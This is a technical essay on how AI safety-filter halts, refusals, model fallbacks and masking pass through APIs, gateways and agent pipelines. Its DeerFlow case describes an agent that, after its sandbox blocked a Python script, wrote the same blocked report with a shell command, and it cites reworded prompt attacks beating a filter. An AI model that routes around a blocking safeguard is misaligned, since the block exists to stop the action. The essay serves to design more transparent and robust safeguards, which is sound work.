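Training can also make a filter judge mostly the question and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this error in an early version of HaloGuard 2.0. When they gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A filter like this will cut off the answer to a nurse's question about overdose thresholds, whether that answer is a careful warning or a set of harmful instructions. A second round of training on matched pairs and other corrective examples reduced false positives across six test sets from 1,465 to 912.

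The HaloGuard 2.0 filter takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token when one graphics processor handles 64 streams at once. This average measures total capacity. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and scores one token from every stream, so a single stream can advance at only about 42 tokens per second. If a model generates text faster than that, the product must delay the text or send some of it unchecked, unless the filter scores several tokens per step.

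### Recognising an answer that was cut short

When a filter stops a response mid-stream, the calling program needs a signal that the text it received is incomplete. Anthropic sends the "refusal" stop reason and its details in a message near the end of the stream, after any partial text. A program that saves text as it arrives and doesn't check for this message will store the partial text as a complete answer.

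In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the finish reason "stop" can arrive before the filter's last verdict, as it does in Microsoft's sample of a harmless answer. "Stop" means that the model has finished writing, but the filter may still be checking the text. A program that closes the connection then will miss the last verdict, so programs should keep reading until the service closes the stream and treat the text as provisional until then.

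A stream can also end early with no sign of a filter. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that answers from GPT-4 on Azure broke off with the finish reason "stop" when the asynchronous filter was on, but were complete in the default mode. The problem seemed to occur only when the model drew on the developer's own documents through Azure's search service. A volunteer moderator suggested that asynchronous filtering might be interrupting the stream, but nobody in the thread confirmed a cause.

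The report is more than two years old and concerns an old model, so it is weak evidence about Azure today. It does show that such a fault is hard to detect, because Eley could tell that answers were missing their endings only by reading them or comparing the two modes. In structured output, a completion field like the one in the insurer's summaries also reveals this fault if the field comes last, because an answer that breaks off early will lack it.

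### What to do with the text already sent

A fragment can mislead more than an empty string because it can look like a complete response. Suppose the insurer streams its summaries, and the filter stops one just before the sentence about self-harm. The database then receives only two sentences, about a flooded kitchen and a slow claim, and the second program again finds no concerns.

If the recipient is a person and the filter has already checked the delivered text, the application can usually leave that text on the screen and mark it as incomplete. The notice should appear where the text breaks off, because a reader may otherwise take the last sentence for the conclusion. But a fragment can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is harmless. For example, instructions for relighting a gas boiler may stop before the step about checking for leaks. Withdrawing the whole answer is safer in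 such cases.

Programs should normally discard the fragment and record that the filter stopped the response. The insurer's database would record "not assessed: filter block" and leave the summary empty. If the provider requires a reset after a refusal, as Anthropic does, the program must also keep the fragment out of the conversation history. On Azure, Microsoft still charges for tokens generated before the filter acted, even if the program discards them.

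An application that uses an asynchronous filter may have to remove text it has already displayed. Microsoft recommends doing so and supplies character positions for the flagged text, but it measures them from the start of the prompt, so a program that applies them directly to the answer will remove the wrong passage. The positions are also coarse. In Microsoft's example of a blocked request for song lyrics, the flagged range runs from character 65 to character 1,056, so the program has to remove nearly 1,000 characters and cannot pick out a few offending words.

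A notice should replace the withdrawn text, or the text disappears without explanation. Even with a notice, the application cannot take back text that the user has copied, a screen reader has spoken or another program has stored. An application that passes text on as it arrives is therefore better off with a buffered filter.

Structured output allows partial recovery after a halt. Director-Class AI's *Halt Recovery Patterns*, the manual of a library that stops unsafe streams, describes three settings. The first returns the last valid version of the output before the halt and the position of the halt. The second returns only the details of the halt, for cases where a reviewer must approve any release of the text. The third keeps the raw fragment for investigators and marks it as invalid. The library never adds missing brackets or invents the rest of a value.

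That restraint matters because many programs repair broken JSON automatically. If the insurer's model had written "flooded kitchen" and "five-month delay" in a list of concerns when the filter stopped it, a repair tool could close the list and produce a valid record that omits the most serious concern. Returning to the last valid point carries a similar risk, because valid output can still be incomplete. The program has to record where the filter stopped the response alongside the recovered data, and it should not count the assessment as finished. Repair is more dangerous with a half-written tool call, because closing a bracket could cause the incomplete call to run.

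## How does a halt reach the agents and tools that come next?

A tool call is text that a program acts on. To write a file, for example, a model generates the tool's name and arguments, such as the file's path and contents, and the agent's code runs the tool with them. If a filter stops the response while the model is writing the arguments, the code may receive a call that is cut off but looks ready to run.

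Suppose a model is writing a command to delete the folder "reports/old", and the filter stops it after "reports". If a repair tool then adds the missing quotation mark and bracket, the command is valid and deletes every report.

### The DeerFlow case

DeerFlow is an open-source system for running agents, published by ByteDance. DeerFlow's *[runtime] Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026) traces a run in which a user asked the model Kimi K2.6 for a summary of the past week's political and economic news:

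1. The agent searched the web several times and began to write its report to a file.
2. A response arrived with the finish reason "content_filter" and a call to the file-writing tool. The contents broke off in the middle of a sentence about Donald Trump's visit to China.
3. DeerFlow ran the call anyway and saved the incomplete report.
4. The agent wrote the file again, and the text broke off at about the same place.
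5. The agent checked the file's size, found 2,596 bytes and tried other ways to write it. DeerFlow's sandbox blocked a Python script but let through a shell command that lacked its closing line.
6. The agent kept trying until someone cancelled the run.

DeerFlow chose its next step by checking whether a response contained tool calls, and ignored the finish reason. The agent's only evidence of a problem was a file that was too short, which it apparently attributed to a fault in the writing tool. Each retry was a request for the same report, so the filter probably stopped it for the same reason. Such loops can also cause customers to lose access, because some providers restrict or suspend accounts after repeated violations.

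Five days later, DeerFlow's *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly* (2026) described the fix, a small component that runs after the model's response arrives and before any tool starts. It runs at that point because code that handles model errors would not detect the problem, since the response is not an error. Code that handles tool errors acts after the tool has started, and a loop detector acts only after the first damaged file exists.

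When the component finds both a safety stop signal and at least one tool call, it takes four steps:

1. It clears the tool calls, including the copy in the provider's raw data. A leftover copy could leave the conversation with a call that never gets a result.
2. It keeps the text that the model has already written and adds an explanation for the user.
3. It records the stop signal, the detector that found it, and the names and number of the suppressed tools.
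4. It leaves the tools' arguments out of that record, because they may contain the text that the filter blocked.

The last step guards against a known kind of leak. LiteLLM, for example, found that its guardrail logs could include internal request data, such as headers, when a custom guardrail returned the whole request.

DeerFlow's component recognises only the stop signals on its list. By default these are "content_filter", Anthropic's "refusal" and several Gemini codes. The GLM models end a filtered stream with "sensitive", so an operator who uses them has to add that value. A custom list of detectors replaces the default one, so an operator who enters only a detector for GLM switches off detection for Anthropic and Gemini.

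A stricter rule would run a tool call only if the response carries the stop signal that the provider uses for normal tool calls. This would cover safety codes that nobody has listed yet, as well as calls cut off at the length limit, which are just as incomplete but which DeerFlow's component deliberately leaves alone. But the developer would have to know every provider's normal signal. A mistake would block legitimate calls, although users would notice that sooner than a truncated file.

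### How programs lose the signal

DeerFlow received a clear stop signal but did not act on it. Other systems lose the signal before it reaches the agent, often in a gateway, which lets an application use one format for many providers. The gateway has to translate each provider's stop signals into a shorter common list. LiteLLM's *Output* lists five values for its gateway: "stop", "length", "tool_calls", "function_call" and "content_filter". Gemini's code for a malformed tool call becomes "stop", which is also the value for a finished answer. LiteLLM keeps the original code in a separate field, so an agent can still tell the two apart if its developer knows about that field.

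Translation code can also drop a safety signal by mistake. In April 2026, astralhpi reported in *fix(gemini): propagate safety filtering info for Vertex AI and Gemini responses* that the Bifrost gateway lost Gemini's safety signals during conversion, so callers always saw "stop". One route didn't translate the finish reason at all. Other routes could misclassify a blocked prompt, which comes back with no answer, as a malformed tool call. An automated reviewer warned that, even with the proposed fix, a blocked prompt without a stated reason could still come out as "stop". DeerFlow's component would not work behind such a gateway, because it would have no safety signal to detect.

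The default for unknown codes is especially important because providers keep adding new ones. *bugfix* (unsync, 2024) proposed conversion code that returned "stop" for any stop reason it did not recognise, so a new safety code would look like a normal ending. By contrast, *language_models*, a change to the code editor Zed's support for Gemini, treats any unfamiliar reason for blocking a prompt as a refusal and logs an error.

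A gateway may report every block, but in a different format on each route. API7 describes one that ends a filtered chat stream with an error whose code is "content_filter". On the route that follows Anthropic's format, the error has no code field, so a program that looks for that code will miss the block.

Some systems report a block as an exception, an error that interrupts a function and passes up through the functions that called it until one handles it. Agent code often contains broad handlers that catch any ordinary error and carry on, which can turn a block into a missing value. Datadog therefore built its AI Guard filter to raise a kind of exception that these handlers do not catch.

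Datadog's own tracing code did not catch the block exception either, as avara1986 explained in *fix(ai_guard): fix blocked requests not appearing in APM and LLM Observability* (2026). The code never closed the trace of a blocked request, so the whole trace was missing from the monitoring tools. The first fix caught every exception, but it also marked cancelled requests and normally closed streams as errors. The next version caught only ordinary errors and the block exception.

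A software update can change the form a halt signal takes. LiteLLM used to raise an exception when OpenAI's filter stopped a stream. The update *fix(utils.py): don't raise error on openai content filter during streaming* removed the exception and passed on the finish reason, as OpenAI itself does. After that change, a program that relied on the exception would see the stream end normally unless its developer added a check for the finish reason.

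A program that validates its data can still miss a halt. According to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, a streamed response has empty content if a filter blocks the output. Validation often checks only that a field exists and contains a string, and an empty string passes, so the program also needs a completion field, as the insurer's did.

### Three reports out of four

A halt is harder to notice when other parts of a task succeed. For example, a manufacturer might use three agents to prepare a weekly safety memo on its four factories. The reader agent summarises the factories' incident logs in parallel, with a separate branch of work for each factory. The analyst agent then compares the summaries, and the writer agent drafts the memo.

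At the factory in Hull, a cleaner has mixed bleach with an acid and released chlorine gas. A filter for dangerous chemistry blocks the summary of the accident. The code that collects the summaries skips the missing one and passes on the other three. The analyst finds only two sprained wrists and a broken guard rail, so the writer reports a quiet week. A check for empty strings would not help, because every summary the analyst received is complete.

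*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental defence that drops branches in this way. A planner divides a question among three workers, and a synthesiser combines their answers. At each hand-over, a filter compares the text with 20 known attack phrases. If a sentence is too similar to one of them, the filter forwards an empty string and the branch ends. The synthesiser receives only the remaining answers, and the system returns a refusal only if none remain or a final filter blocks the combined text. The run's trace records each block, but the published procedure does not pass that record to the synthesiser.

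When text scores just below the blocking threshold, the same filter keeps only the first two sentences and does not mark the cut. The next model may therefore treat a fragment of a tool's result as the whole result.

Dropping a branch is a reasonable response to an attack because it keeps the attacker's text away from the other models. Blocking early also saves work, which made runs with prompt attacks about three times as fast on one open model and four times as fast on another. On harmless inputs, Hossain and colleagues measured false positive rates of zero with both open models and 3.3% with GPT-5. With so few mistaken blocks, their test provides little evidence of how well a synthesiser works when a useful answer is missing.

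A count of the expected results would show that some are missing. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days and the tool returns three of five. The tool's response gives the total as five and includes a note that the results are partial. A careful agent can therefore report the three orders and point out that two are missing, which it could not do if the response gave a total of three and no note.

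### Exception, denial or pause

Once a program recognises a block, it can end the run with an exception, return a structured denial to the agent, or pause and wait for a person. A structured denial is a tool result with a field that marks the call as blocked.

| Method | Effect on the run | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The run ends unless other code handles the error | Blocks that make the remaining work unsafe or pointless | A broad handler hides the block, or earlier actions remain half finished |
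| Structured denial | The agent learns of the block and continues | Blocks of one call when the agent has a safe alternative | The agent keeps retrying or finds a way round the block |
| Pause | The program saves the run and waits for a decision | Complete calls with serious effects | Work piles up, or a hurried reviewer approves too much |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, supports all three. Its guardrails check a run's input and output. If a check fails, it triggers a *tripwire*, and the library throws an exception and halts the run, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. Input checks run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the run halts. A developer can make the agent wait for the check instead. Otherwise, the code that handles the exception has to identify which actions the agent has already taken, because halting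 the run does not undo them.

The SDK's tool guardrails check a call before the tool runs and the result afterwards. They can let it through, throw an error, or reject it with a message to the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, the message is an instruction to remove secrets before calling the tool. OpenAI's separate guardrails library rejects the call by default and lets the agent explain the problem to the user, but developers can set it to throw an exception instead.

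The moderation component in LangChain, another agent library, can similarly end the run with a message, raise an error, or replace the flagged content and continue. By default, it ends the run with an apology that names the flagged categories. Like Bedrock's canned messages, this message can be mistaken for an answer.

The wording of a denial affects what the agent does next. AgentWarden, the system in Sidik and Rokach's *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), removes blocked calls from the model's response and tells the agent in a fixed sentence that the operation is not permitted. In a test of 500 tasks, it intercepted 447 calls and blocked 26.2% of them, including about 22 harmless file writes. The agent receives the same sentence for a forbidden command and a mistaken block, so the sentence doesn't help it decide whether to try another tool, ask the user or stop.

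The guardrails that Naik and colleagues tested give more specific feedback, such as the name of a missing argument, and allow two retries. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails enabled the agent to complete 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed, but caused it to fail two of the 429 it had previously completed.

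These guardrails check for mistakes, such as missing arguments and unnecessary calls, not harmful content. Detailed feedback helps an agent correct a mistake, but after a policy block it could help the agent find a version that gets past the filter. Even without such feedback, the DeerFlow agent replaced a blocked Python script with a shell command. A denial should therefore apply to the action, whichever tool carries it out, and indicate whether the agent may try again.

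A pause gives that decision to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out how it works:

1. The run records a request for approval and does not execute the tool.
2. The library returns the pending request together with the saved state of the run.
3. The application approves or rejects the request, perhaps hours later.
4. The same run continues from the saved state.

This also works when the call comes from an agent nested inside another. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to show the reviewer the exact proposed action and to block it if the review times out. Half-written calls should not enter this queue, because a reviewer who saw only "delete reports" could not know that the model meant "reports/old". The program should discard the partial call and, if the policy allows another attempt, have the model write it again from the start.

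A pipeline also needs checks in the right places. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the manufacturer's three agents formed one chain, the analyst in the middle would have neither. Tool guardrails cover functions the developer has defined as tools, but not built-in tools such as the shell or, according to OpenAI, calls that hand a task from one agent to another. OpenAI recommends placing a check next to each tool that can change something.

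### The cost of stopping everything

If every block ended the whole run, long tasks would become impractical, because false positives add up over a run as they do over a stream. At the same assumed rate of 0.5% per check, 100 independent checks would stop 39% of harmless runs. A developer whose agent failed that often might well weaken the filter or switch it off, and users would lose protection against real harm.

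Halting only the branch where the block occurred loses much less work. If the 100 checks are spread evenly over four branches, each branch has an 11.8% chance of a false positive, and an average run still delivers about 3.5 of its four reports. But a run still has a 39% chance of missing at least one report, so halting a single branch is safe only if every later step receives notice of what is missing.

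Some later steps cannot go ahead without the blocked input, even if they are told it was blocked. The analyst can calculate an accident rate for three factories and label it as covering only those three, but it cannot conclude that no factory had a serious accident. A payment system should not release money if a filter has blocked the fraud check. The developer has to specify which inputs each step requires, and the code should stop any step that lacks one.

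A block in one branch may also be a sign of problems in others. ChannelGuard's workers can read from a shared memory, so a malicious instruction that the filter catches in one branch may already have reached another in different words. Reworded attacks succeeded against ChannelGuard in 57% to 67% of tests, depending on the model. If the block suggests an attack through a shared source, it is safer to stop all branches that used the source until someone has checked that source.

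### A minimal halt message

To carry a halt forward, each program has to pass on a message that the next one can read. Some products already have a suitable format. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, can return a message with the role "exception", a type and a text. A gateway from WSO2 reports which guardrail intervened, what it did, why, and whether it acted on the request or the response. A pipeline with several branches also needs to know which branch stopped and what the agent had already done. For the Hull factory, a minimal message could look like this:

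```json
{
  "status": "halted",
  "branch": "hull",
  "stage": "output",
  "reason": "content_filter",
  "native_reason": "SAFETY",
  "actions_completed": [],
  "retry": false,
  "record_id": "H-0417"
}
```

As in the insurer's system, the next program reads "status" first. "Native reason" preserves the provider's own code, which a gateway might otherwise lose. An empty list of completed actions means the agent changed nothing before the halt, so no cleanup is needed. "Retry" prevents a loop like DeerFlow's, and the record number identifies the entry in the audit log. The message has no field for the partial text or the tool's arguments, so it cannot spread blocked content to the other agents.

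In the manufacturer's pipeline, the message would travel as follows:

1. **Reader.** The provider stops the Hull summary. The code discards the fragment, clears any tool calls, writes the log entry and creates the halt message. The other three branches finish normally.
2. **Analyst.** The code expects four results and counts three summaries and one halt. It gives all four to the analyst, which compares the three factories it can assess. The code then attaches this status to the comparison:

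```json
{ "status": "partial", "expected": 4, "completed": 3, "halts": ["H-0417"] }
```

3. **Writer.** The model drafts the memo. Above the draft, the code inserts: "This memo covers three of four factories. A safety filter withheld the Hull summary (H-0417)."
4. **Sending.** The company requires all four factories in the weekly memo, so the guardrail on the email tool pauses the run. The safety manager looks up H-0417, opens Hull's original incident log and reads about the chlorine.

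The code inserts the notice in the third step because a model writing a short memo may leave it out. The count in the second step also catches a branch that crashes before sending a halt message. The code would then find three summaries, no halt message and one factory unaccounted for, and it should report a technical failure instead of a block.

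## Can a system give a different answer without hiding the block?

The manufacturer's memo had to wait for the safety manager because it had no summary of the accident in Hull. The reader agent could have used another model to write one. With a fallback like this, the pipeline delivers all four reports, and a mistaken block does much less damage. But the result looks ordinary and may lack the usual evidence of a block, such as an empty answer or a safety stop reason.

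A system can also mask part of the text or rewrite it. In each case, the system needs to signal to the next program that the text is a substitute.

### Anthropic's fallback

A program that calls Anthropic's API gets a fallback only if it asks for one. It adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request, along with a header that turns on the feature, which is still in beta. The setting can list up to three models to try in order, or it can leave the choice to Anthropic:

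```json
{ "model": "claude-fable-5", "fallbacks": "default" }
```

Suppose the reader agent sends the Hull log to Claude Fable 5 with this setting, and the filter blocks the request as a biological risk. Anthropic then runs the same request on the model it recommends for that category. Reduced to the relevant fields, the response might look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5",
  "content": [
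    {
      "type": "fallback",
      "from": { "model": "claude-fable-5" },
      "to": { "model": "claude-opus-5" },
      "trigger": { "type": "refusal", "category": "bio" }
    },
    { "type": "text", "text": "A cleaner mixed bleach with an acid ..." }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
      { "type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5", "output_tokens": 0 },
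      { "type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-5", "output_tokens": 140 }
    ]
  }
}
```

The "model" field names the model that answered. The fallback block names both models and gives the reason for the switch, and the usage record lists every attempt. But the stop reason is "end_turn", the same as for any finished answer, so a program that counts blocks by looking for the "refusal" stop reason will miss this one. A program that extracts only the text will discard the fallback block.

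Only a filter's refusal triggers this kind of fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded or the program has exceeded its rate limit, the program receives the error as usual. If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal and may name a model to try directly. The program therefore needs code to handle both fallback answers and refusals.

If every model on the list refuses, the program receives the last refusal, and the usage record still contains a "fallback_message" entry for the final attempt. That entry shows only that a fallback model ran, so the program also has to check that the stop reason is not "refusal" before it counts the result as an answer.

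Some requests have no fallback. Anthropic recommends no second model for requests refused as attempts to extract a model's reasoning, so those refusals stand. A batch request that includes the "fallbacks" setting fails with an error. The setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. If the reader agent used a tool that called Fable 5 again, that call would need its own "fallbacks" setting.

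### When the first model has already started

If the filter acts part-way through an answer, the result depends on whether the program is streaming.

In a stream, the API closes the unfinished piece of content, inserts the fallback block and lets the second model continue from the text already written, so one paragraph can contain text from both models. The second model does not receive the first model's reasoning or tool calls. Because the stream's opening message names Fable 5, a program that records the model at the start will credit the whole answer to Fable 5. To credit the second model, the program has to take that model's name from the fallback block or from the usage record at the end.

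Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial text, and the second model answers from the beginning without seeing it. The response looks as if the filter had acted before any output. The only evidence that it acted later is Fable 5's entry in the usage record, which lists the output tokens the model had produced. A non-streamed response is easier to audit because one model wrote all the text the program received.

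Anthropic tells developers to leave out any tool call from before the switch when they send the history with the next turn. The program should not run those calls either, or it could repeat DeerFlow's mistake of acting on a call that the filter interrupted. The fallback block has to stay in its original position, because the API uses that position to check the reasoning on either side and may reject a history without the block.

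### Later turns without a fallback block

For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model took over. If the program keeps requesting fallbacks, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the second model, which saves paying for an attempt that the filter would probably block again. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a short code calculated from the earlier messages) rather than the messages themselves.

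These later turns have no fallback block, because no model declined anything on that turn. The program can identify them from the usage record, which has an entry for the second model and none for the one it requested:

| What happened | Fallback block | Usage record |
|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | None | Requested model only |
| The filter acted before any output | Before the answer | Requested model with no output, then second model |
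| The filter acted mid-answer, with streaming | Between the two models' text | Requested model with partial output, then second model |
| The filter acted mid-answer, without streaming | Before the answer | Requested model with partial output, then second model |
| A later turn went straight to the second model | None | Second model only |

If the filter acts on the third turn of a 12-turn conversation, the second model may write ten of the answers, but only one of them will carry a fallback block. A team that used these blocks to count Fable 5's answers would get 11 instead of two. Sticky routing is also not guaranteed. Anthropic warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time, so a conversation can switch back and forth between models, and the program has to check every turn.

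The same record matters when comparing models, since a test score may combine answers from two models. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a setting that records which model produced each answer.

### What people see in Anthropic's apps

The Claude app has the opposite default and switches models automatically unless the user turns the feature off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the second model for the rest of the conversation, so the user can still see the change on later turns. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic at first weakened answers without notice when requests were about developing advanced language models, but since June 2026 the visible fallback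 has covered these requests too.

A user can turn off the "Switch models when a message is flagged" setting. The conversation then pauses when a request is blocked, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. This suits someone who would rather rephrase a question than get a weaker answer, or a researcher who must use the same model throughout.

The notice may still puzzle a user who typed nothing unusual, because the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, any of which can trigger a switch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the first request of a session includes information about the project, so a folder of security software may cause a switch before the programmer has asked about security. Anthropic's *Model configuration* suggests starting a session without custom instructions and add-ons to see whether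 they are the cause, although that session will still send directory names and the state of the project's files.

Claude Code's effort setting controls how much a model reasons, and a fallback model normally keeps the level of the blocked request. For example, a session on Claude Opus 5.5 at its default of "medium" stays at "medium" when it falls back to Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 normally runs at "high". Anyone comparing the answer with Opus 4.8's usual work would need to know both the model's name and the effort level.

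A fallback can also lead to a refusal later. When the filter flags a biology request on Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, Claude Code moves the session to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own biology filter and no fallback for it, so the next flagged question ends in a refusal. A toxicologist could get an answer with a notice to one question and a refusal to the next, even if the second was no riskier.

The pause does not work when Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own task, because nobody may be watching it. If the user has chosen to be asked about each switch, a flagged subagent now fails and returns the error to the main agent, which decides what to do about the unfinished task. Before version 2.1.318, the subagent switched models regardless of the user's setting, so someone who had chosen "Ask each time" to keep a job on one model could still have received work from two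 models.

Claude Code can also switch models when the first is overloaded, if the user has listed alternatives. That switch lasts one turn, while a switch after a block lasts until the user changes back. A different model name alone doesn't show that a filter acted, so the notice has to give the reason.

### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI's coding tool Codex began sending some requests to a different model before all its versions could notify users of the switch. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that automated monitors would look for suspicious cybersecurity activity on the new GPT-5.3-Codex model. It warned that people doing security work "may be impacted", but did not say that their requests might go to another model.

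OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an undated help page, explains that the company's monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. When the page was written, only the latest alpha version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice of the switch, and OpenAI expected to add notices to its other versions within days. The request logs already showed the name of the model that responded.

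That was how one subscriber found out. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber described a session that suddenly became slower and felt different in the afternoon. They turned on detailed logging and found a response from 12 February with these values, among others:

```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "error": null,
  "incomplete_details": null,
  "model": "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"
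}
```

Three of the four fields described a normal result. Only the model's name showed the substitution, and a user would check it only if they already suspected a switch. The subscriber later reported that the substitution had happened again even though they had verified their identity, the step OpenAI recommended for regaining access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Codex's developers added the missing notice in stages. After one change, *Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model*, Codex compared the model that the server reported with the one the user had requested. If they differed, it showed one warning per turn, with directions for verifying the user's identity. But programs built on Codex received this warning as an artificial user message that began with "Warning:", so they had to search the message text to detect a switch.

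On 17 February, *Feat* (Rao, 2026) added a notification with separate fields for the original model, the new model and the reason for the switch. The only available reason was "high-risk cyber activity", but Rao intended the format to cover other kinds of switch later, such as those caused by limited capacity. According to the project's *Commit graph*, another change followed less than seven hours later because the comparison of model names could report downgrades that had not happened. Codex had been reading the model's name from both the header and the body of the response. Rao removed the check on the body because only the header was certain to use the right form of the name. Other programs that compare names could make the same mistake if they request a model by a short name and receive its full, dated one.

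Some of the switches to the weaker model were mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report errors. An account-level switch sends even harmless requests to the weaker model, so a notice about "high-risk cyber activity" may appear beside a request to rename a button. OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with checks on single requests in most cases.

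Users kept complaining after the notices were introduced. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects their reports, including one from April about routine work on an interface with no security-related prompts. These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people seldom report correct flags. But the notices at least let users report a switch that they might otherwise mistake for the model getting worse.

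OpenAI's API may respond to suspicious cybersecurity traffic with a "cyber_policy" error instead of an answer from a weaker model. OpenAI warns developers that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a developer who tries out a task in Codex and then builds it on the API cannot assume that a flagged request will still produce an answer.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

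OpenAI announced in early September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Later that month, after users had noticed their chats changing models, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT switched models message by message and would name the active model if asked. ChatGPT would still name the active model when asked in October, when OpenAI began sending such messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant.

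OpenAI meant the second model to handle distress better, so this switch was not a downgrade like Codex's. Still, disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a change. Someone who has talked to the same model for months may notice a sudden difference in tone at a bad moment and blame themselves for it. With a label on each rerouted message, they would know what had happened without having to ask.

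### Masking part of the text

Masking replaces only the sensitive parts of an answer. In Amazon Bedrock, a guardrail can either block text that contains personal data or replace each item with a tag for its type, such as NAME or EMAIL. Readers can see from the tag that something was removed. The rest of the answer is often still useful. For example, a summary of an insurance claim usually doesn't need the customer's phone number.

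A program can't tell from the tag alone whether a guardrail masked part of a text or blocked all of it. When developers use Bedrock to check text against a guardrail without calling a model, the result is "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" in both cases. The detailed assessment shows which action the guardrail took on each item. Without that detail, a program may throw away a usable summary because a phone number in it was masked, or store the company's preset apology as a summary.

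Masking can change the meaning too. Suppose a customer writes that Daniel Reyes, a plumber, flooded her kitchen and that Peter Lowe, a neighbour, turned off the water. If the system replaces both names with the same tag before the model reads the letter, the model has to work out from context who did what. Numbered tags would distinguish the two men without revealing who they are. The final summary should also carry a flag showing that the input was masked, because the model may leave the tags out of its answer.

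### Fixing and re-asking

Guardrails AI, the filtering library whose "fix" setting shortened "damn you!" to "you!", lets a developer choose what happens when a check fails. The choices differ mainly in how easily the next program can distinguish the result from an ordinary one.

| Setting | What the program receives | Can it pass for an ordinary result? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | An error | No, unless other code catches the error and hides it |
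| Refrain | No output | Yes, if an empty answer is possible |
| Filter | In structured output, every field except the one that failed | Yes, if the missing field is optional |
| Fix | A corrected version | Yes |
| Re-ask | A new answer from the model | Yes, and it may have no visible flaw |

"Exception" is the only option that signals the block by default. The others can leave a record in the library, which keeps the model's original output and a history of recent calls. A developer can compare the original with the final text or look up which check failed. But if a program passes on only the final text, the next component doesn't receive that record.

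Re-asking resembles the repair prompts in the filter around PLLuM, with a limit that the developer sets on the number of attempts. It is a good way to fix a wrongly formatted date, but it is riskier when the check concerns the subject of the text. If the insurer's self-harm filter re-asked instead of blocking, the first summary would fail because it mentioned that the customer had thought about hurting herself. The model might then write that she was "very upset about the delay". This version would pass as fluent, complete and correctly formatted, and the completion field that caught the earlier failures would be set to true. The second program would find no concerns, and the claims handler would again move on to the kitchen without knowing that the customer had thought about hurting herself.

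"Fix" could cause the same loss by deleting the sentence. Neither the filter nor the second program would report a problem, since the text they checked really did contain nothing about self-harm. The insurer could prevent this by having the code attach a notice to any altered summary:

```json
{
  "status": "altered",
  "action": "reask",
  "category": "self_harm",
  "attempts": 2,
  "record_id": "L-2093"
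}
```

The database could then accept an altered summary as a description of the claim but reject it as a basis for recording "no concerns". The letter would go to the trained staff, as it did when the filter reported a halt. If the check had only corrected a date, the category would show that, and the letter could go through without review.

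## Should a safety intervention ever be hidden from the user?

The insurer's altered summary misled its readers because nobody had thought to attach a notice. Anthropic chose to omit one when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It planned to weaken the model's answers to some requests about AI development without telling the users. It dropped the plan within two days, after protests, but by then both sides had publicly given their reasons.

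### The Claude Fable 5 case

Fable 5 became available on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic described new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

The post did not mention a fourth safeguard. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, a 319-page report on abilities and risks, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the main passage. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on the systems that train large language models or on the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these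 requests, but less effectively, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed these methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of the model's weights, or a small set of extra ones, to change how it answers.

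Prompt modification changes the prompt without telling the user. Steering and fine-tuning change the model rather than the text, so even a complete record of prompts and answers would not reveal them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company imposed the restriction because it feared that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect developers who ignored the terms. The company estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

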